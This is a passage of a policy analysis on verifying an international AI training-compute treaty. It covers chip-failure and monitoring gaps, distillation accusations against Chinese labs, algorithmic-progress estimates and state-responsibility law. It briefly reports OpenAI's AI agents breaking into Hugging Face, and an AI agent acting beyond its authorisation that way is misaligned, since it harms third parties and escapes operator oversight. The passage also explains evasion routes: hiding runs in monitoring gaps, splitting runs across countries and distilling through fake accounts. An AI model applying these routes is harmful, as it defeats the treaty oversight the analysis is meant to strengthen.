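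An agreement could require operators to hand over every failed chip. The verifier would match its serial number and test it before removing it from the accounts. An operator that was cheating would then need a real dead chip for every chip it diverted. But the verifier couldn't tell from a dead chip whether the operator had damaged it on purpose, for example to destroy a record inside it.

Many faults also leave no dead chip to hand over. *Leto* (2026) cites ByteDance figures showing that 22.7 per cent of training failures ended with a restart on the same hardware, and a study of 256 chips in which 73 per cent of failures could end that way. Some defects are intermittent, and ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty chips. An operator who reported a fault might therefore be telling the truth even if the returned chip passed a short test.

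Readings from before a fault can sometimes support the operator's claim that the hardware malfunctioned. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) found unusual temperatures in the eight hours before some faults in a ByteDance cluster. But Lablup compared 751 measurements across its ten chip failures and found none that gave a consistent warning for every type of failure, so a fault without a warning isn't necessarily suspicious.

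Inspectors could watch repairs, in person or by camera, to check that technicians didn't remove chips or alter the monitors. This would be a lot of work. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many failures needed repair by the supplier. If those rates apply to servers, a million chips in 125,000 servers would have about 80 to 210 failures a day, each of which might need a repair. The operator would lose money while it waited for an inspector, and the host state might refuse to let foreigners into a military site. Even an inspector who saw the whole repair would not know what had happened before it.

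Extra sensors would reduce the number of gaps. If two sensors are each out 1 per cent of the time, independently, both will be out only 0.01 per cent of the time. But a power cut can stop both. About 13 per cent of the fault tickets in the ByteDance cluster concerned the building or its environment. If the same proportion of sensor outages affected both sensors at once, both would be out about 0.14 per cent of the time, 14 times as often as with independent failures. Two sensors can also disagree, and the verifier would then have to work out which one was wrong.

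Lost connections alone would cause regular gaps in monitoring. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a monthly failure rate of 0.057 per cent for the links between servers and network switches at the Chinese company Alibaba. At that rate, a million chips with one link each would lose about 19 links a day.

The parties could therefore agree on how much monitoring an operator may lose before it has to explain itself or shut down. A limit of 1 per cent sounds strict, but it would be far too loose. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

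10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours.

A run of about 700,000 chip-hours would need only 42 minutes a year from each of a million chips. If those chips could go unmonitored 1 per cent of the time, the gaps would add up to enough for 126 such runs. Scattered gaps are much less useful to a cheat than one long gap covering thousands of connected chips, so a better rule would limit how many chips in the same building could go unmonitored at once.

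If an outage exceeded the limit, the operator could turn off the affected chips until the monitors worked again. Koopmanschap and Barten follow the MIRI draft in treating a verified shutdown as the fallback when monitoring can't provide enough assurance. A shutdown would prevent further hidden work, though it would be expensive for an honest operator and its customers. But if a flood had cut off a building's monitors for eight hours, switching off the chips afterwards wouldn't show what they had done during those hours.

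## Explaining a rival's sudden gain in capability

If hidden training gets past the monitors, the first sign may be the model it produces. Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in one member state then releases a model as good as one that an American company trained two years earlier with 10²⁶ FLOP. American officials had expected the rival company to take much longer to catch up, and they suspect it broke the limit.

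DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a similar case, though no treaty was involved. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). DeepSeek's developers credited better algorithms, among other things, while OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying. Both explanations could be right, and there is still no public measurement of how much each factor contributed.

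### Possible causes and the traces they leave

Hidden training is only one possible explanation for a sudden gain. The company could have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It could have found or stolen a better algorithm, or stolen a finished model's weights. It could be using more compute on each answer. Or it could have trained the model to do well on well-known tests without making it much better at anything else.

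| Cause | Queries to rivals' models | Price of answers | Published methods | Error patterns | Chip use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Millions, often through disguised accounts | Low if the new model is small | May leave out the source of the training text | Repeats the stronger model's odd mistakes | Modest training |
| Better algorithm | Normal | Often lower | A new method that others can repeat | Its own | Within the limit |
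| Stolen algorithm | Normal | Often lower | Vague, or close to a rival's unpublished work | Its own | Within the limit |
| Stolen weights | Few or none | Similar running costs to the original | Don't fit the model | Almost identical to the original's | Little or no training |
| More compute per answer | Normal | High, with slow answers | Longer reasoning or repeated attempts | Old errors return when time is short | Heavy inference |
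| Training tuned to tests | Normal | Unchanged | Little that is new | Good on old tests, poor on new ones | Modest training |
| Hidden training | Normal | High or low | Don't account for the gain | Its own | More than declared |

Prices are a weak clue because a company can sell answers at a loss to win customers. Published methods are more useful, since a verifier can train two small models, one with the new method and one without, and compare them. But a method that halves the compute needed for a small model may save a different proportion on a large one, and a full-scale test could break the limit.

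Shared mistakes can be strong evidence of copying. Suppose the stronger model makes five strange mistakes, and an unrelated model would have a 5 per cent chance of repeating each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that an unrelated model would repeat all five is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The main innocent explanation for shared mistakes is that people post AI-written answers online, where another developer's software may collect them.

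Even a perfect match would show only where the model got some of its training text. A company could copy a rival's model and also carry out a forbidden training run. Only the chip records bear directly on the accusation, and a company that had hidden a run would have tried to keep it out of those records.

### Checking that the gain is real

Before looking for the cause of a sudden gain, the verifier should test the model on new questions. Suppose the model scores 90 per cent on a well-known test but 60 per cent on 200 new questions of the same difficulty. The margin of error on the lower score is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Most likely, the developer tuned the model to the test, or the test's questions got into its training text.

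The verifier also has to make sure it is testing the right model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude. According to the report, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and its customers thought the answers came from its own model, Kimi. Anyone testing Kimi through that service could have credited Moonshot with an ability that belonged to Claude.

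If the developer has published the model's weights, the verifier can avoid this problem by running the model on its own computers. It could also compare the weights with those of any model the developer might have stolen. AI Frontiers described security at American AI laboratories as "shockingly lax" in 2025, so theft is a realistic possibility. A developer that keeps its weights private would have to let inspectors make the comparison.

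### How distillation works

The developer sends a large number of prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the error

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. This is the same calculation as in ordinary training on text. The student learns faster because the answers are already good, and nobody has to repeat the training that made the teacher good.

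Answers that include the teacher model's reasoning are especially useful because the student model can learn the steps as well as the conclusion. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series. The current dispute is about distillation without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it accuses Chinese companies of using fake accounts to get access anyway.

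### The accusations against Chinese companies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Lawfare reports that in February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said others had distilled their models. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

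In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they also criticized DeepSeek's widely reported training cost of $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of data from distillation. The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese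 government awareness", which is weaker than saying the government ordered them.

Anthropic's September report accused seven laboratories. Five were also in the government's advisory (Z.AI is the name Zhipu uses outside China), and the other two were Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gave 2026 figures for five of the seven.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
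| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The companies can't be ranked by their totals because the periods are too different. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily average is more than half of Alibaba's.

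The exchanges also had different purposes. Moonshot's figure may include requests that it forwarded only to serve its customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with research on model design, so it could have gained better algorithms as well as copied answers.

A company can distil a model without querying it. Anthropic says data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. In a case like that, a search for queries from the accused company could find nothing.

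### How Anthropic identified the companies

In February, Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to specific laboratories through internet addresses, technical information attached to the requests, and signs of shared equipment. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems.

Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

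Together, these clues are good evidence that the laboratories used Claude without permission. An innocent customer might share an internet address with MiniMax by chance, but would be unlikely to match its product schedule too.

Requests to an AI model are harder to attribute when several companies use the same intermediaries. These businesses, known as "transfer stations", resell access to American models and conceal who is using it. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could therefore correctly link an account to Alibaba but still misidentify which company sent a particular request.

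Anthropic reported "high confidence" in its attributions but didn't give an error rate. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American policy group SCSP, describes the companies' counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. The government's advisory supports Anthropic's claims to some extent, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic, in which case the two accusations aren't independent.

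### What the accused replied

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that companies use worldwide and says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology.

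The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment, and The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The ministry has a point about double standards if American companies distil Chinese models too. But Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate and objects to the fake accounts, stolen payment details and disguised locations. Xinhua's report of the ministry's reply doesn't mention any of these.

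Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* says that the US advisory "provided no evidence". The advisory makes specific claims, including which models each company targeted and how it routed its requests, but outsiders would need the underlying records to check these claims. A treaty body would face the same problem if it relied on logs from a company that competes with the accused.

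### Proof of copying doesn't measure its effect

Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models. In February, Anthropic said that its rivals' advances depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted, but gave no figure. In September, it said that its own experiments had produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. Those experiments are good evidence that distillation could have helped the laboratories a great deal, but they don't measure how much it did.

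The timing doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. SCSP uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. On this index, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025. The US agencies say that the distillation campaigns began by late 2024, so the known campaigns could explain only the last few months of that narrowing. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns continued. Perhaps distillation had less effect than the agencies believe, or it kept the gap from growing further. There may also have been earlier campaigns that nobody noticed.

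Release dates can at least rule out some claims about individual models. According to CyberScoop, DeepSeek allegedly distilled models including Grok 4. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1, so distilling Grok 4 can't explain R1's original success.

A developer could measure the effect of distillation by training the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. But only the accused company would have the necessary data and methods. The experiment would also require another training run, which might need approval under the treaty. Training a pair of smaller models would use less compute, but the benefit of distillation may change with model size.

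Indirect evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation may soon emerge. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that, according to early results from Anthropic, new safeguards have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation has been essential to Chinese progress, that progress should slow, though it might not if the laboratories can switch to another company's models. Anthropic says that Zhipu did this when it found one Claude model too well protected.

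### How much compute the model should have needed

The company in the treaty case could say that its gain came from better algorithms. To test this, a verifier could estimate how much compute an honest developer would have needed by the time of the release, but published estimates of how fast that amount falls differ widely.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly the threefold annual drop that Scher and colleagues cite. An Epoch AI estimate from December 2025 put the drop at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. A MIRI estimate from the same month put it at 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up to a level someone else had already reached.

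If the compute requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then a result that once took C₀ operations will take

C = C₀ / rᵗ

after t years. For the model that matches a two-year-old result of 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimates lead to opposite verdicts.

| Drop in compute needed per year | Compute needed two years later | Possible under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No, by a small margin |
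| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | Yes |

The conclusion depends on whether the estimated rate is above or below √10, or about 3.2-fold a year. An American official using the threefold estimate would conclude that the model must have exceeded the limit, while a Chinese official using the sixfold estimate would conclude that it may have stayed within it.

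Even the threefold estimate can't support a firm accusation. Ho and colleagues' 95 per cent range for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which puts the compute required after two years between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The starting figure is also uncertain unless the American company has disclosed it. If the original model took 30 per cent less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threefold estimate would give 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new model would be legal.

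The estimates for catching up seem the most relevant, because the company was matching an existing model. But followers can catch up quickly partly because they can copy, so these estimates may already include the effects of distillation. A verifier who used them to show that better algorithms could explain the gain, then added distillation as a separate explanation, might be counting the effects of distillation twice.

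All three estimates also describe a period without a treaty, when researchers could experiment freely. If an agreement limited research or large experiments, algorithms would probably improve more slowly, and a sudden gain would be more suspicious than these rates imply. But the rates are averages, and an invention like the transformer can bring faster progress.

### What a surprising model can prove

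Suppose that, before the release, the American government thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the company had carried out hidden training. Suppose it also thought that 80 per cent of companies that had done so would release a surprisingly good model, compared with 20 per cent of honest ones. The release then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the chance of hidden training to about 17 per cent. The government would have good reason to question the company, but sanctions would be hard to justify at that probability.

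The likelihood ratio could even be below 1, because a company that had broken a treaty might keep its best model secret or let only its government use it. If only 10 per cent of cheating companies would release such a model, the ratio would be 0.5, and a release would lower the estimated chance of hidden training to about 2.6 per cent.

Proof of distillation could also reduce the suspicion. If cheating and honest companies were equally likely to distil, and distillation alone could produce the whole gain, the chance of hidden training would return to 5 per cent. It wouldn't fall to zero, because the company could have done both. If distillation could explain only half of the gain, some of the extra suspicion would remain. The verifier would therefore need to know how much distillation had contributed, and the public record on the Chinese companies doesn't include that information.

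A company might clear itself of one breach by admitting to another. Under the MIRI draft, an unfamiliar algorithm could be evidence of forbidden research. Distillation could also exceed the draft's limits. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February account averaged 2,000 tokens each, training a model with 70 billion weights on them once would take

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP,

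which is just above the level at which the draft requires approval. With the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the figure would be about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the draft's limit for post-training.

AI Frontiers criticises a proposed strategy in which states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed close to dominance. It warns that a state could misread ordinary activity and start a needless conflict, or wait for better evidence and miss a real threat.

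An inquiry could begin with steps that expose little of the company's confidential information, such as giving the model new test questions and comparing its errors with those of the models it is likely to have learned from. American companies could search their logs for queries from the accused company. The verifier could then ask for the company's training records, including weights saved at different stages, and repeat short stretches of training to see whether it got the same weights. If the records were complete and accounted for the finished model, they would be much better evidence of innocence than a published paper about a clever algorithm. If the company refused to provide them, the verifier would have to go back to investigating the company's chips.

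In a few cases, the model itself could be strong evidence of hidden training. Suppose the company published a model with two trillion weights, all of which it used for every token. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could have trained it on at most

10²⁵ / (6 × 2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹¹ tokens.

Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. If a rival's model had more than twenty times as many weights and could recall passages from far more text than the agreement's limit allowed for training, its owner would have to explain how. The owner might say that it had trained a smaller model first and enlarged it near the end, which takes less compute. The verifier would need the training records to check this.

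## When private firms, smugglers or researchers abroad break the rules

An accuser could prove from training records that a company broke the limit and still not know whether its government was involved. An agreement binds states, but companies own most of the chips, smugglers move some of them, and researchers can change countries. The accuser must therefore establish which machine or person did the forbidden work, which organisation directed it, and whether a state is legally responsible. Logs and bank records may show who did the work and who directed it, but state responsibility is partly a question of law.

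### When the developer doesn't know

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. If a foreign government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was involved, OpenAI could have given an honest but false denial.

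If the agents had seized someone else's chips and started a forbidden training run, the logs might have led to OpenAI's machines, but not to an employee who had ordered the run, let alone an official.

The law of state responsibility has no obvious place for such an agent. Milanovic (2020) explains that a state can act only through human beings, and that attribution means treating certain people's acts or omissions as the state's own. An accuser would therefore have to connect the agent to a person who started it, gave it access or failed to supervise it. If a ministry ran the agent, the accuser could probably connect it to the officials in charge, though the ministry could argue that none of them had decided to break the limit. A treaty could avoid that argument by treating whatever an agent does as an act of its operator.

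### Whose acts count as the state's

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts often rely on them, although they aren't a treaty. A United Nations volume collects the articles, the official commentary and later decisions that cite them.

A state isn't responsible for everything its citizens and companies do. These four articles matter most for an AI agreement:

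- Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, armies and courts. What they do in an official capacity counts as the state's act, whatever their rank and whether they are national or local.
- Article 5 covers bodies that aren't organs but have legal power to do part of the government's work. The state answers for them only when they use that power.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
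- Article 11 covers private acts that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

Under Article 4, a national government is responsible for a violation even if only a provincial official knew about it. The commentary cites a case in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that the governor of Arizona had to respect the international commitments of the United States. If a Chinese province or an American state ordered a forbidden training run, the national government would be responsible, even if no national official knew about it.

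Article 5 makes a state responsible for a company's conduct only when the company is using governmental powers that the law gave it. In the commentary's example of a railway company with police powers, the state answers for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. Similarly, if a law gave a cloud provider the power to inspect customers on the government's behalf, the state might have to answer for a false inspection report, but it wouldn't automatically answer for a model the provider trained for profit. If the provider was only obeying ordinary regulations when it checked its customers, Article 5 wouldn't apply.

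Owning a company doesn't by itself make a state responsible for what the company does, because international law normally treats the two as separate. One tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible when its national oil company seized property, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. Board minutes showing that officials ordered a training run would be far better evidence than a list of shareholders.

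Article 11 requires more than approval. In a 2002 case, unknown people seized a war crimes suspect in Yugoslavia and took him to Bosnia, where he came into the custody of a NATO-led force. The court found that the force had only benefited from the kidnapping and had not adopted it. A government that used an illegally trained model could argue that it, too, had only benefited. That argument would be weak if the government had taken over the project, knowing it was illegal, and continued the training.

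### How much control is enough

Article 8 doesn't define control, and two international courts have set different tests.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set the stricter test in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped them choose targets. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support. But for the contras' abuses to count as American acts, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

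In the Tadić case of 1999, the appeals chamber of the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this test too demanding for organised groups. It asked instead whether the state had "overall control" of the group. Providing money and equipment wasn't enough. The state also had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, but it didn't need to have ordered each act.

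The ICJ rejected that reasoning in 2007, in the case Bosnia brought against Serbia over genocide at Srebrenica. It said the looser test stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". It also pointed out that the tribunal tried individuals and didn't need to rule on state responsibility.

Under an AI agreement, the choice of test could decide whether a government is held responsible for a company's violation. Suppose a government gives a company 10,000 chips, pays for its electricity and approves its research plan each year. The company then trains one model above the limit. Under the effective control test, the accuser must show that officials directed that particular run. Under the overall control test, it might be enough to show that they helped plan and supervise the programme.

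The subsidy may prove nothing. If a government supports every large AI company in the country, it will have paid both the companies that broke the limit and those that obeyed it, so the payments will have a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Failing to prevent a private violation

A state can also break its obligations by failing to stop someone else, under what lawyers call a duty of due diligence. In 1924, a commission of jurists advising the League of Nations considered the murder of foreign officials on Greek territory and concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and catch the criminals.

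A state's responsibility can change during an event. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, but didn't treat the seizure itself as an act of the Iranian state. The Court treated the occupation as Iran's own act from the point when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities endorsed it and decided to continue it.

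In the Srebrenica case, the Court didn't attribute the massacre to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide. An AI verifier could likewise find that a government had nothing to do with a forbidden run but should have stopped it. To reach that finding, the verifier would need to know what the government knew, when it knew it, and what it could have done.

### Treaties with stricter rules

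States can agree to answer for more than general international law requires. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states bear international responsibility for their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. A government therefore can't excuse a private satellite operator's breach by showing that no official ordered it. But the treaty doesn't define "national activities", so states may disagree about which of them is responsible when a company from one country launches from another.

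Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do. States must also apply these laws to their citizens abroad. If a citizen secretly makes a chemical weapon, the state is therefore not automatically in breach, provided it has passed and enforced the necessary laws.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, mixes these approaches. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. It must "not permit" any entity in its jurisdiction to exceed the training limits, and it "ensures" that large clusters are in declared facilities. But it only has to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips that could form new clusters.

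If a private company trained a model above the limit, its government could say that it had banned such runs and hadn't permitted this one. The accuser could reply that the government had promised to prevent them. Classifying the duty as one to achieve a result or one to make an effort may not settle the dispute. In one case in the United Nations volume, the European Court of Human Rights said that Italy had to achieve a certain result, but then judged Italy partly by what more it could have done.

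The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to prove what the developer intended. But the accuser must still find out who the developer was and whether the state is responsible for the developer's actions.

### Evidence of direction, tolerance and ignorance

A government may have ordered a violation, knowingly allowed it, or known nothing about it. The table shows evidence that could support each conclusion in four cases.

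| Case | The government directed it | The government tolerated it | The government didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains above the limit | An order, or a secret contract that specifies the model | Warnings that the regulator left unanswered | False reports to the company's own regulator |
| Smugglers supply a laboratory with unregistered chips | Officials ordered or paid for the chips | Customs repeatedly released suspicious shipments | Forged papers that had fooled competent inspectors |
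| A company rents chips in a third country | Officials chose the provider or set up the front company | The home or host state ignored the provider's reports | Intermediaries had hidden the real user from both states |
| Citizens run a forbidden project abroad | State salaries, or progress reports to a ministry | The home state knew and took no legal action | Private funding and a false account of the work |

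Evidence that a government told a company to break the rules is usually in that government's own files, so an accuser may need an intercepted message or a defector to get it. It is easier to fake evidence that the government didn't know. A government that wanted a forbidden model could tell the company to file false reports with the regulator, then present those reports as proof that the company had deceived it.

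A government's response after it learns of a violation is harder to stage. It can stop the run, secure the weights, open its records and prosecute those responsible. Suppose, for illustration, that the accuser sends the government the location of a suspicious cluster, and that 70 per cent of governments that tolerated the violation would do nothing, compared with 10 per cent of those that hadn't known. Inaction would then have a likelihood ratio of 7, which would raise a 20 per cent suspicion of tolerance to about 64 per cent. But an innocent government might also be slow because a court had to approve the search.

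### What smuggling prosecutions prove

American prosecutors can use bank transfers, shipping papers and messages to connect individuals to a shipment and to a company, and a court can test that evidence. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a supposed property company as a front. The Supermicro indictment alleges a much larger scheme.

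But these cases concern American export law. To convict a smuggler, prosecutors don't have to prove that the Chinese government asked for the chips or that anyone used them for a particular model. A guilty verdict could establish who moved the chips without showing that China was responsible. An acquittal wouldn't clear China either, since the defendants might have been the wrong people.

Whether China is responsible for a purchase may depend on who the buyer is. If one of the Chinese universities or research institutes that C4ADS found buying restricted chips is an organ of the state, its purchase could count as China's own act under Article 4. If it is legally separate, the accuser would need evidence under Article 5 or Article 8. Chinese law would be relevant but not decisive, because a state can't avoid responsibility by denying that a body is an organ when it acts as one.

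Under Article 13, a state breaches an obligation only if it was bound by that obligation when the act occurred. Smuggling chips in 2025 couldn't breach an AI agreement signed in 2028, although keeping them in an unregistered cluster afterwards could.

### Chips rented in another country

A company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting access to them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the American Institute for Security and Technology, describes rented computing as "a path of least resistance". It cites reports that users linked to China reached cloud services through intermediaries in countries with looser rules.

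Such a rental can involve several countries. A Chinese company might use a Singaporean intermediary to rent chips in Malaysia from an American provider. Malaysia would host the chips, but the American provider might have the only detailed records, and the Chinese government might be the only one that knew the customer. The MIRI draft's rule covers entities within a party's "jurisdiction", a word that could apply to several of these states at once. Each could truthfully say that another was better placed to stop the run.

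A device that reports a chip's location might not identify the host state. Tang and Tran say that early versions are accurate only to within a few hundred miles. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore and Malaysia, so a genuine reading could place the chip in the wrong country.

The customer could split the work among countries, as it could among providers. If ten countries each hosted a tenth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, each would host 10²³ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's ceiling but well above its approval threshold. Keeping every share at or below that threshold would take at least 100 rentals. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted suggested that if a job could be split about ten ways, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower.

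Rules about remote access can create evidence of what a government knew. In January 2026, the United States began reviewing licence applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, and applicants have to disclose prospective remote users. If a disclosed user later trained a forbidden model, the US government would find it harder to claim it couldn't have known. That claim would be more plausible if the user had hidden behind a shell company.

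In February 2026, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring some foreign use of cloud computing under export controls. Tang and Tran warn that tighter cloud rules could push customers back towards smuggled hardware. The evidence would then be in shipping papers, which are often harder to obtain than a cloud provider's billing records.

### Researchers who work abroad

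If 30 Chinese or American researchers move to a country outside the agreement and start a forbidden project, their nationality alone doesn't make their home government responsible. But if the government sent them, it can't avoid responsibility by calling them volunteers, because the commentary on Article 8 mentions "volunteers" sent to neighbouring countries.

The capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann shows how a government can leave its role unclear. A group of Israelis seized him in Argentina in 1960 and took him to Israel for trial. Argentina accused Israel of complicity. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied the charge. The UN Security Council's resolution implied that Israel had at least known of the plan and consented to it. The commentary leaves open whether Israel directed the captors or only consented to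 their plan.

The accuser could look at who paid the 30 researchers, who received their results and whether their old jobs were waiting for them. Their home state might have little power to stop them, even if it wanted to. It could cancel their funding, prosecute them when they returned and ask the host for help, but it couldn't legally send police into another country to switch off the chips. The MIRI draft addresses this problem by denying chips to states outside the agreement and requiring members to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop projects in those states.

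### A. Q. Khan and Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory until 2001, also led a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A company in Malaysia had made the parts, and Malaysian police later accepted that it hadn't known what they were really for.

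In February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said the government had never authorised his sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan questioned Khan itself but didn't let foreign investigators interview him, and he later withdrew his confession. Investigators established a great deal about the network's sales, but no public inquiry proved that Pakistan's leaders had ordered them.

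The accuser might not have needed that proof, because Khan ran a state laboratory. Under Articles 4 and 7, a state is responsible for an official who acts in an apparently official capacity, even if the official abuses the position or disobeys instructions. The defence that nobody authorised the supply would have been weak if Khan used his office to provide the technology and stronger if he acted purely as a private dealer, though the same sale could have elements of both.

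Even if Khan's acts counted as Pakistan's, they weren't necessarily illegal. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council didn't require all states to adopt laws against this kind of trafficking until April 2004, two months after Khan's confession. An AI agreement would have the same gap if an important supplier of chips or expertise stayed outside it.

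### Strict responsibility or proof of control

An agreement could hold each state responsible for every violation on its territory, or only for violations it is proven to have directed. To compare the two rules, imagine 20 violations by apparently private groups, five of which were secretly ordered by their governments. Suppose the verifier can prove government direction in only one of those five.

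Suppose there are 20 violations, five of them ordered by governments, and the verifier can prove who gave the order in only one case. If the agreement requires proof of direction, the verifier will hold one government responsible, and the other four that cheated will escape. Under strict responsibility, it will hold governments responsible for all 20 violations, including the 15 they didn't order. In some of those 15 cases the government may have been negligent, but in others it may have done everything that anyone could reasonably expect.

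There is a good case for holding states strictly responsible, since a forbidden model is just as dangerous if a private company trained it. The host state can also inspect the building and arrest the staff, while a foreign accuser often can't. A rule that required proof that the state directed the violation would encourage governments to cheat through private companies and keep nothing in writing.

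However, strict responsibility could discourage governments from reporting violations. The MIRI draft requires a party that discovers an illegal run to report and stop it, but its article on training doesn't say whether that party has still broken the agreement. If reporting the run meant admitting to a breach, a government might prefer to shut it down quietly.

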